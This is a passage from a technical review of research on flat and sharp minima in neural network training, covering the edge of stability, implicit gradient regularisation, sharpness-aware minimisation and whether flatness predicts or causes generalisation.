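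But all these points compute the same function, so the learning rate affects which weights gradient descent reaches but not the model's predictions. The limit affects predictions only if it excludes every setting of the weights that computes a particular function, including the flattest. This can happen in the same model. If the target is y instead of 1, the largest eigenvalue is at least 2y at every minimum, so at a learning rate of 0.1 gradient descent can't settle on a fit to any target above 10. In the linear model with the solutions (1, 2) and (5, 0), by contrast, the largest eigenvalue is 5 everywhere, so gradient descent can settle on either solution at any learning rate below 0.4 and on neither at any higher rate.

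Training that starts near a minimum beyond the limit doesn't always diverge. Suppose the weights in the rescaling example start at (5, 0.21), where the curvature is about 25, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weights jump back and forth across the valley in growing swings, and the loss rises from about 0.001 to 8.4 in 12 steps. Then the swings die down, and the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is about 12.8. The large errors push the weights towards the flat part of the valley, which is the same drift that label noise causes.

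Gradient noise makes the limit stricter. Suppose half of the examples have a curvature of 2, the other half have a curvature of 28, and all have the same minimum. The average curvature is 15, so at a learning rate of 0.1 full-batch gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum with every step. SGD with one example at a time multiplies the distance by 0.8 or, when it overshoots, by 1.8. One step of each makes the distance 1.44 times as large, so SGD can't settle there. This is one reason to expect SGD to end at flatter minima with small batches than with large ones at the same learning rate.

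### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that successful training runs usually don't stay below the limit throughout. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. They called the rise "progressive sharpening" and the state that follows it the "edge of stability".

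In one run, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The training loss spiked about 215 steps later, then continued to fall with many small rises. In another run, they waited until the sharpness had levelled off at 200 and then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

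Without the limit, training would reach much sharper regions. When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with steps so small that gradient descent was practically continuous, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the limit at that peak would require a learning rate under 0.0009, which would make training impractically slow.

With cross-entropy loss, however, sharpness usually drops near the end of training because the network becomes very confident. Sharpness also rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues didn't claim that sharpness is related to generalisation, and said they didn't know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way.

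Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, attributed the hovering to a negative feedback loop. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how it works. Suppose the weights are swinging by a distance x to either side of a central point along the steepest direction. The gradient at either end of a swing has three main parts:

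gradient at the centre + pull back towards the centre + ½x² × gradient of the sharpness

The pull has opposite signs at the two ends of each swing and averages out. The last part depends on x², so it has the same sign at both ends. On average, the steps therefore reduce the sharpness as well as the loss, and wider swings reduce the sharpness more. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings shrink, the last part fades and the sharpness can rise again. The sharpness can't change on the parabola used to derive the limit, because a parabola's curvature is the same everywhere.

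Cohen, Damian and colleagues then derived an equation for the average path. While the sharpness is below the limit, this path follows the loss downhill. At the limit, it leaves out the part of the movement that would increase the sharpness. The equation closely predicted the long-term paths of several kinds of practical networks, whereas the continuous path without this correction moved away from gradient descent once the sharpness reached the limit. A higher learning rate therefore changes where training goes as well as its speed. However, the derivation is informal and assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

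The rescaling example ended at 12.8 instead of 20 because it has no progressive sharpening. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that simple models often end well below the limit. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent ends just under 2/η, and proved why.

Other optimisers have different limits. For the usual form of momentum with setting β, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give a limit of (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness in their experiments rose to this value and levelled off. When β is 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η, so momentum allows minima nearly twice as sharp as plain gradient descent does at the same learning rate. Momentum helped Liu and colleagues' networks to leave the bad solutions they started near, but probably not through this limit, because momentum loosens it. With SGD, the sharpness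 stays lower when the learning rate is higher or the batches are smaller, but it doesn't level off at a fixed value.

Adaptive optimisers in effect give each weight its own learning rate, so the limit applies to the curvature after the weights are rescaled accordingly, not to the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, also oscillates at its limit and drifts towards regions where it can take longer steps. Large language models are usually trained with variants of Adam, so 2/η isn't the limit on how sharp their solutions can be.

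### Implicit gradient regularisation

Steps of finite length have an effect even below the stability limit. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked it out by comparing gradient descent with a continuous path downhill. On the continuous path, the gradient changes along the way. Over a time η, the weights move by approximately

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the start and H is the Hessian. Gradient descent uses the starting gradient for the whole step, so it moves by −η∇L and misses the second term. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the missing term is what you would cancel by adding a penalty to the loss. Gradient descent therefore stays close to the continuous path for

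L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The added term is called the implicit gradient regulariser. It resembles the penalty that Geiping and colleagues used to replace gradient noise, except that theirs averages the squared gradients of separate blocks of images. The implicit regulariser is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't eliminate any minima or help training escape from one. It only changes the path the weights take, which can change where they arrive on a connected set of minima.

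In the rescaling example, the modified loss is L × (1 + (η/2)(w₁² + w₂²)). A higher learning rate therefore leads to smaller weights, which in this model means a flatter minimum.

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training image, those trained at higher learning rates had smaller gradients, lay in flatter regions of the loss surface and had better test accuracy. Barrett and Dherin mainly compared the networks at the point in training where test accuracy peaked, but they report consistent results with other stopping points. They also explicitly added the penalty when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy improved by more than 12%. This shows that the penalty can help, but not that an ordinary learning rate produces a large enough penalty to matter.

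The formula holds only for small steps. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as a known case for testing a measurement method, and restricts it to sufficiently smooth losses and small learning rates. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that, below the stability limit, the formula described gradient descent slightly better than the plain continuous path did, but that it failed at the edge of stability. Most of the difference between gradient descent and the continuous path arises there, so this penalty can't account for most of what a high learning rate does.

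### When the limit affects predictions

In some networks, a limit on sharpness does restrict the function. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes a line with kinks in it. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, build on a 2021 theorem by Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry. If such a network fits every training example under squared error and gradient descent can settle there, then

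sum over kinks of (change in slope × g) ≤ 1/η − ½

Each change in slope counts as positive, whichever way the line bends. The weight g is largest for kinks in the middle of the training inputs and falls to almost zero for kinks at the edges, which have few examples beyond them. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at 0 and about 0.00017 at 0.9.

At a learning rate of 0.01, the sum can be as high as 99.5. At 0.4, it can't exceed 2, so if all the kinks are near the middle of the data, the slope can change by only about 14 in total. The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any scaling of the weights. Dinh and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to this result, because although rescaling the weights can make a smooth function's minimum sharp, it can't produce a flat minimum for a function with large bends in the middle of the data.

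Qiao and colleagues extended the theorem to networks that don't fit the data exactly, which adds a term that depends on the remaining training loss. When the labels are noisy, a line through every point has to zigzag, and in their example the sum grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, n. Gradient descent then can't settle at any interpolating solution unless the learning rate is below about a constant times 1/n².

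One experiment tested the effect of the learning rate by training a network with 100 hidden neurons on 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function. At a learning rate of 0.4, the network learned a line with few kinks. At lower rates, the line had more kinks and eventually followed the noise. The error was lowest at an intermediate rate, because too high a rate excludes the true function along with those that fit the noise.

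This is strong evidence that the learning rate can determine which function a network learns. It is weaker evidence that minima with equal training loss generalise differently, because the smooth solutions did better partly by not fitting the training data.

The theorem is also weak near the edges of the data. With one input variable, few examples are near the edges. But in a 100-dimensional ball, over 99.99% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius, so if the examples are spread evenly, nearly all of them are near the edge.

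Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that high input dimension badly weakens the benefit of flatness. A neuron can then easily respond to only a few examples, so its weights can be large without adding much to the curvature of the average loss. Many such neurons can memorise noise at a flat solution, which they call "neural shattering".

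For two-layer networks and inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, they showed that the worst gap between training loss and expected loss on new data still shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. But it can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving n^(−2/(d+1)) takes 32 times as many examples when d = 9, and about 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 99. For solutions with a low weight norm, the gap has an upper bound that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples.

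One experiment trained a network on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of 10 inputs, using a learning rate of 0.9. The sharpness hovered around 2.2, as the formula predicts, and each neuron responded to at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. The first run shows that a very flat solution can overfit badly. The comparison doesn't establish that the high learning rate caused the overfitting, because the two runs also differed in weight decay.

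Real data rarely fill a ball evenly. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) showed that how much the learning-rate limit helps generalisation depends on how easily a single neuron can separate a few examples from the rest. If the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional flat pieces, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. The limit is therefore more useful for data with a simple structure.

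Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the opposite extreme, because a flat cut can separate any one of them from all the others. Each example can therefore have its own neuron. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that a network with at most n neurons can then fit any n labels with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the size of the largest label. For 1,000 random labels of 1 or −1, this bound is 1.003. Such a solution is within the stability limit at any learning rate up to about 1.99, although it has memorised noise.

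Training followed the same pattern. In 50 dimensions, with a noise variance of 1, a network trained on points from a sphere soon fitted the noise and had an error of 1.02 against the true values, compared with 0.07 for points from 20 lines. The researchers also compared 30,000 MNIST images with random inputs, using the same function to generate the labels. The network quickly fitted the noise on the random inputs, but fitted little of it on the images for tens of thousands of steps. All these results are for networks with one hidden layer, whereas in a deeper network each layer changes the geometry of the next layer's inputs.

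### High learning rates early in training

People usually start with a high learning rate and lower it later, which raises the stability limit on sharpness. Sharpness can then rise again, so the limit at the end of training doesn't explain why a high initial rate often gives a better final network.

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) offers an explanation based on the order in which a network learns patterns. It considers data with two kinds of pattern. The first is simple enough for a linear classifier but noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The second comes in only a few nearly identical forms, so a network can memorise it from few examples, but a linear classifier can't use it. Suppose 20% of the training examples contain only the first kind, 20% only the second and 60% both.

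With a low learning rate, the network memorises the memorable pattern first. It then classifies the 60% correctly, so these examples produce almost no gradient, and the network has to learn the noisy pattern from the remaining 20%. With a high learning rate, noise in the steps disrupts the precise arrangement of weights that the memorable pattern requires. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the data, and learns the memorable one after the learning rate falls.

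Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained with random noise added to every gradient has a higher test error when the learning rate is low than when it is high, even if its training loss is at least as low. So the learning rate can determine how well the solution generalises, even among solutions that fit the training data equally well. The proof doesn't depend on the sharpness of the solutions.

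A test of this idea on images used a version of CIFAR-10 with a small, easily memorised patch. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch and 64% had both. A network trained with a low learning rate learned the patch quickly and reached about 70% accuracy on images without one, compared with about 83% for the same kind of network trained on the original dataset. With a high initial rate, the network did not learn the patch until the rate dropped. The patches were designed to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a real network, but not how much it contributes on ordinary images.

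In a second experiment, which used unaltered images, Li and colleagues added random noise inside a network trained at a low learning rate and reduced the noise later in training. Accuracy on held-out images rose by 4.72 percentage points, so at least part of the benefit of a high learning rate seems to come from noise.

### Weight norm and sharpness

When the learning rate is very small and the starting weights are small, gradient descent often ends at a solution with a low weight norm. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, studied how this bias towards low norms interacts with the stability limit. They trained networks from identical starting weights to the same training loss and changed only the learning rate, so their results are especially relevant to whether solutions with equal training loss differ.

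In these experiments, the critical learning rate was 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training reaches with tiny steps. Below it, changing the learning rate made almost no difference to the final norm or sharpness. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly in line with 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the norm generally rose. The pattern was the same for fully connected networks, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

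The solutions with the lowest norm never had the best test results. On 5,000 MNIST images with squared error, test loss was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose again at higher ones. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared error.

A simple model shows how an intermediate learning rate can be best. It predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, a linear rule whose coefficients are the squared weights. Suppose the true rule is x₁ + x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness at any solution that fits this example exactly is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). The last column is calculated assuming that x₁ and x₂ are independent in new inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

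| Solution | w₁² | w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Learning rate at the limit | Expected squared error on new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest norm | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 0.083 | 1.25 |
| True rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0.167 | 5 |

The solution with the lowest norm puts all the weight on the larger input, and the one with the lowest sharpness puts it all on the smaller input. Suppose gradient descent reaches the solution with the lowest norm that the limit allows. At a learning rate of 0.08, this is the solution in the first row. At 0.1, the limit is 20 and the solution is exactly the true rule. At 0.12, the coefficients are about 1.83 and 0.58, and the expected error rises to 0.87.

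This example uses convenient numbers, but Matveev and colleagues proved more generally that, in their version of the model, neither the lowest norm nor the lowest sharpness gives the lowest expected error. Barrett and Dherin's two-weight model can't show this conflict, because its squared norm and sharpness are proportional at every minimum, and raising the learning rate lowers both.

In practice, gradient descent only approximately follows the rule of taking the lowest-norm solution within the limit. As the learning rate increases in the simple model, training often diverges before the rate is high enough to force it to the flattest solution. Matveev and colleagues suggest that this may be why test loss doesn't always rise again at high learning rates, since training would diverge before reaching solutions flat enough to have higher test loss.

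## Whether flatness predicts or causes better generalisation

The claim that flat minima generalise better can mean that flatter networks tend to have lower test error, that the flattest solutions always generalise, or that making training favour flatter solutions lowers the test error. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses a support vector machine to illustrate how a quantity can predict generalisation without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that separate two classes by a fixed margin. It needs large weights when the classes lie close together, so large weights are a sign that new examples may be hard to classify. But doubling the weights after training doesn't change any classification, so their size can't cause the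 errors. Flatness could likewise accompany good generalisation without contributing to it.

### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early test of the correlation in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each. To stop differences in fit from explaining the results, they ended each run when the training cross-entropy reached about 0.01 and discarded the few networks that never reached it. They then compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the test error minus the training error.

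They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalisation gap. For sharpness, this is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A score of 0.5 therefore means that sharpness ranks 75% of pairs correctly.

The best measure was a version of Keskar and colleagues' sharpness, based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their own size, before the training error reaches 10%. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.484, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The correlation was only 0.073 for the norm of the weights. It was −0.537 for a measure based on the largest singular value of each layer, so that measure usually ranked pairs the wrong way round.

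But an overall score can mislead, because a measure that tracked the network's depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting. The table gives the scores from these comparisons for the best measure and for a similar one that moves the weights in random directions instead of the worst direction. Dropout switches off random neurons during training.

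| Setting that differs | Sharpness in the worst direction | Sharpness in random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.505 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.147 |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.186 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.215 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.315 |

The depth-only measure averages 0.11 on this test, so sharpness captures more than one setting. But a higher learning rate could lower both sharpness and the generalisation gap without one affecting the other. To test for this, the researchers took pairs of networks and measured how much knowing which was sharper helped to predict which generalised better, given up to two of their settings. The best measure removed at least 5.4% of the uncertainty, more than any other they tested. The effect is small, and the other five settings could still account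 for it. They call their method only a small step towards identifying causes.

Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging because they argue that it hides complete failures, and that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its worst prediction. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. For each change in a single setting, such as increasing depth from 3 to 4, they trained ten networks at each value and checked whether each measure predicted the direction in which the gap changed.

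Every one of the 24 measures was wrong about every pair for at least one such change. A flatness measure from the PAC-Bayes family predicted the effect of increasing depth from 3 to 4 well, but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Only 328 of 4,000 changes in width affected the gap by more than chance, so the low scores for width in the table may partly mean that there was little to predict.

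This is a very strict standard. If several things affect generalisation, predictions based on even a real cause will sometimes be wrong, and with enough comparisons they will probably fail completely in at least one. But the failures show that you can't rely on sharpness to predict which of two particular networks will generalise better.

### Larger networks and distribution shift

Both of these studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, which corrects for rescaling, on larger networks too, including transformers. A positive correlation in this table means that sharper networks had higher test error, as the theory of flat minima predicts.

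| Networks | Number | Correlation on similar data | Correlation under distribution shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image and text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction | Consistently negative |
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure | No clear trend |
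| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | As low as −0.68 | No clear trend |

The BERT networks came from McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. Their error rates on one type of HANS example ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness barely predicted which networks would do well.

The ImageNet networks hadn't fitted all their training data, so they may not have been close to minima. Partly for this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, where they kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. Even among these, the flattest networks didn't consistently generalise best.

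Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same data augmentation, higher learning rates went with lower sharpness. A high learning rate also often helps a ResNet trained from random weights generalise, so flatness looks beneficial. But CLIP was originally trained on far more varied data than ImageNet, and fine-tuning it with a high learning rate overwrites more of what it had learned. The flatter networks therefore did worse on sketches and other unusual images. In both cases the learning rate could explain the correlation between sharpness and generalisation, even if sharpness itself has no effect.

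These results conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation because many networks trained with it could not reach the target loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found a strong correlation among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, and it disappeared only when they pooled networks trained with different kinds of augmentation. So sharpness can help predict how well convolutional networks generalise when they are trained similarly, but not across much broader collections of networks.

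The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Suppose a model predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, adaptive sharpness is |β₁| + |β₂| when averaged over random directions, and the larger of |β₁| and |β₂| in the worst direction. The coefficients (3, 0) are therefore flatter than (2, 2) by the average measure (3 against 4) but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 against 2). The average predicts generalisation better when only a few inputs matter, and the worst case does when all of them matter. In 200 models of this kind with 200 inputs, 90% of which were irrelevant, even the average had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

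### Other optimisers and longer training

Changing only the optimiser can break the correlation between flatness and generalisation. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 500 correctly labelled images. By adding different numbers of wrongly labelled images, they obtained networks that all fitted the 500 but had very different test accuracy.

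With plain SGD, flatter networks generalised better, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam the relationship broke down. It also broke down with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that explicitly favours flat regions. Neither optimiser generalised much better or worse than SGD, so large differences in flatness came with almost no difference in test accuracy. (For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, switching to Adam did less damage to the correlation.)

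By contrast, the probability that random weights would compute the same function predicted test accuracy about equally well with all three optimisers. This is the volume that Guess and Check measures, so the result supports the volume hypothesis over a simple preference for flatness. The comparison is slightly uneven, because calculating this probability requires the network's answers on the test images, while calculating sharpness requires only the training set.

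Sharpness also depends on when training stops. One network fitted all 500 images after 140 epochs, and its answers then stayed the same for hundreds of epochs while its sharpness kept falling. When Zhang and colleagues later rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9, the sharpness jumped but soon fell back with further training. This supports the view that ordinary training rarely stays at artificially rescaled points.

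### The flattest solutions

Even the flattest solutions do not always generalise. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives a counterexample using two-layer ReLU networks, with sharpness measured by the trace of the Hessian. In the task, each example has d inputs that are either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two.

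When such a network fits every example under mean squared error, the trace is twice the average over the training examples of the squared length of the output's gradient. Suppose only one neuron is active for an example. If its activation is h, its outgoing weight must be 1/h or −1/h, and the squared length is

h² + (d + 1)/h²

This is lowest when h² = √(d + 1), where it equals 2√(d + 1). Wen and colleagues proved that no network that fits the example can have a lower value, however many neurons are active.

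Two very different networks reach this minimum. The first has one neuron for every training example. Each neuron's bias keeps it inactive for all other inputs, so the network memorises the training set and outputs zero for everything else. The second has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two input variables, and is correct on every input. In both networks exactly one neuron is active for each training example, and the trace doesn't depend on how many examples share a neuron. With 30 input variables and 100 training examples, both networks have a trace of about 22.3, but the memorising network is correct on only 100 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs.

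The two networks do differ in the size of their weights. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) analyses a similar pair. With the same numbers of inputs and examples, and h at its best value, its formulas give a squared weight norm of about 485,000 for the memorising network and 68 for the generalising one. Weight decay would therefore strongly favour the generalising network, while a preference for a low trace would favour neither.

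Removing the biases reverses the result. Wen and colleagues proved that, without biases, the flattest networks all generalise on this task if the number of training examples grows slightly faster than d. Without a bias, a neuron that is inactive for an input is usually active for the opposite input, so it responds to about half of all inputs and can't easily memorise just one.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, extended the positive result to multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. They studied two-layer networks without biases, with ReLU or a similar activation. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the number of training examples, n, is of the same order as the number of input dimensions. They identified a class of bad solutions that rescaling can't make as flat as the flattest solutions. For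 ReLU networks, the trace at these bad solutions is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √n.

Unlike that theorem, a second one rules out bad solutions outside the class. It assumes that the label is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, that the labels contain little noise, and that the network can closely approximate the true function. Under these assumptions, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss that shrinks towards zero as n grows. This partly answers Dinh and colleagues, because rescaling then can't turn bad solutions into the flattest ones.

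Vardhan and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the counterexample because the two use different inputs. The memorising network requires a hyperplane that separates each training example from all the others. Examples with coordinates of 1 and −1 always allow this, and Vardhan and colleagues argue that normally distributed examples don't. But in high dimensions, such hyperplanes usually exist for normally distributed examples too. When each example has 10,000 coordinates, its scalar product with itself is about 10,000, while its product with another example is typically about 100 in size. A neuron whose weights point towards one example can therefore respond to it alone, given a suitable bias.

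The assumption that the networks have no biases therefore seems to matter most. Vardhan and colleagues say their results also hold for networks with biases, but this is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' theorem, which covers any training set that allows such cuts.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A direct way to test whether flatness helps is to train networks to be flatter. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known method, usually called SAM. Instead of minimising the loss at the current weights w, it minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. Finding that highest point exactly would be too slow, so SAM approximates it. Each step works as follows:

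1. Compute the gradient g at w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary step using this second gradient.

SAM therefore needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. For small ρ, the second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss at the current weights and H is the Hessian. The added term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM approximately minimises the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient.

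The uphill move has length ρ however small the gradient is, so SAM keeps overshooting the bottom of a valley. In the rescaling example, where the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², this pushes the weights towards the flattest minimum, much as label noise does. Near the bottom, each step shrinks w₁² − w₂² by a fraction of about 2ηρ², where η is the learning rate. If the weights start near (3, ⅓), with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this difference halves in a little over 3,000 steps. As before, the extra flatness doesn't change the test error in this example.

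SAM often helps on real tasks. Foret and colleagues report better generalisation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks, with the best results at the time on some of them. SAM was also about as robust to wrong training labels as methods designed to handle them.

These gains don't prove that flatness was responsible, because SAM also changes other things. Wen and colleagues trained their small networks with a version of SAM that uses one example at a time and is known to favour a low trace. They used 30 inputs and 100 training examples. Two of the networks include simplified versions of batch normalisation and of layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each example separately.

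| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find a solution that generalises? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In networks with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test results deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs. Seeking flatness can therefore harm generalisation. In networks with layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though equally flat solutions that memorise the data also exist. Low sharpness can't explain why SAM reached the solution that generalises, so something else about SAM must favour it.

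Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, found that in larger networks too, SAM can lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, without improving generalisation. SAM's benefits may come from favouring simpler functions rather than from flatness. Harwani cites a proof by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that in a simple linear model, SAM favours coefficients with a small sum of absolute values, so few of them tend to be non-zero.

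### Sharper networks that generalise better

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato found in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* that regularised networks generalised better on CIFAR-100 than unregularised ones, but tended to have larger top Hessian eigenvalues, meaning they were sharper. If flatness were the reason that regularisation works, the regularised networks should have been flatter. Without regularisation, larger batches led to a larger top eigenvalue, as Keskar and colleagues had reported.

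In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested this more broadly. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer networks on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using matching random seeds. They measured sharpness in three ways, including relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm.

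The regularised networks were often sharper, yet they had better test accuracy and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They also performed better on corrupted images and agreed more with one another across seeds. This was often true even of networks trained with SAM. Among unregularised networks, however, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps. A trend within one group can disappear or reverse when groups are combined (Simpson's paradox).

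Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that a sharp minimum can reflect a more complex function instead of a worse one. In a task with two classes of points, moving the classes closer together made the solutions sharper even when the networks still classified every new point correctly. The boundary between the classes then has to be placed more precisely, so small changes to the weights raise the loss more.

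In the image results, the regularised networks may be sharper partly because they are less confident. Regularisation tends to make networks less confident about their training examples, which by itself raises sharpness under cross-entropy. For example, in a classifier with one weight and two classes, doubling the weight so that the probability of the right answer rises from 99% to 99.99% lowers the relative flatness value about 24-fold (a lower value means a flatter network). Even if confidence explains some of the sharpness, these results contradict the simple rule that the flatter of two networks should generalise better.

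### Grokking as a test of cause

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalises, so researchers can check whether flatness appears before, after or together with generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) did this with a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. It also tracked neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of each class gather tightly around one point. Neural collapse began while the network was still memorising. Relative flatness changed only when generalisation began, and then the solution quickly became much flatter.

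Timing alone can't establish a cause, so Han and colleagues also intervened. Preventing neural collapse didn't stop networks from generalising well, but rewarding sharpness made them generalise much later, even on tasks that don't normally show grokking (ResNets on CIFAR-10, vision transformers on ImageNet and language models on movie reviews). They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, under the same assumptions about the data as in Petzka and colleagues' theory.

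A delay in generalisation doesn't establish that flatness is necessary for it. If the network is still sharp when it eventually generalises, flatness wasn't necessary. A strong penalty can also slow learning for reasons unrelated to flatness.

Another problem is that Han and colleagues penalised an upper limit on relative flatness rather than relative flatness itself, which is slow to compute exactly. The limit includes the squared norm of the last layer's weights. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this limit can change when the predictions don't, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. Suppose three classes have one weight each, with values 1, 0 and −1. Adding 10 to all three leaves every probability the same but raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 302, making the penalty 151 times as large.

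As a result, training with the penalty can push two networks that compute the same function in different directions. Opazo confirmed this in 45 paired tests of a single training step, using deliberately large shifts. Subtracting the average of the classes' weights before computing the penalty solves this problem. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, generalisation was still much worse under the intervention and recovered afterwards, so the effect seems to be real. But the argument from grokking requires that the intervention specifically delay generalisation after memorisation, and the evidence for that was less consistent.

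Harwani tested the opposite intervention by using SAM to make networks flatter. Small transformers learned addition modulo 97 or 113 with weight decay, SAM, both or neither, with five random seeds per condition. SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they continued to memorise. Weight decay alone led to grokking. With both, networks generalised in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone. Since a SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step, adding SAM saves at most about half the computation.

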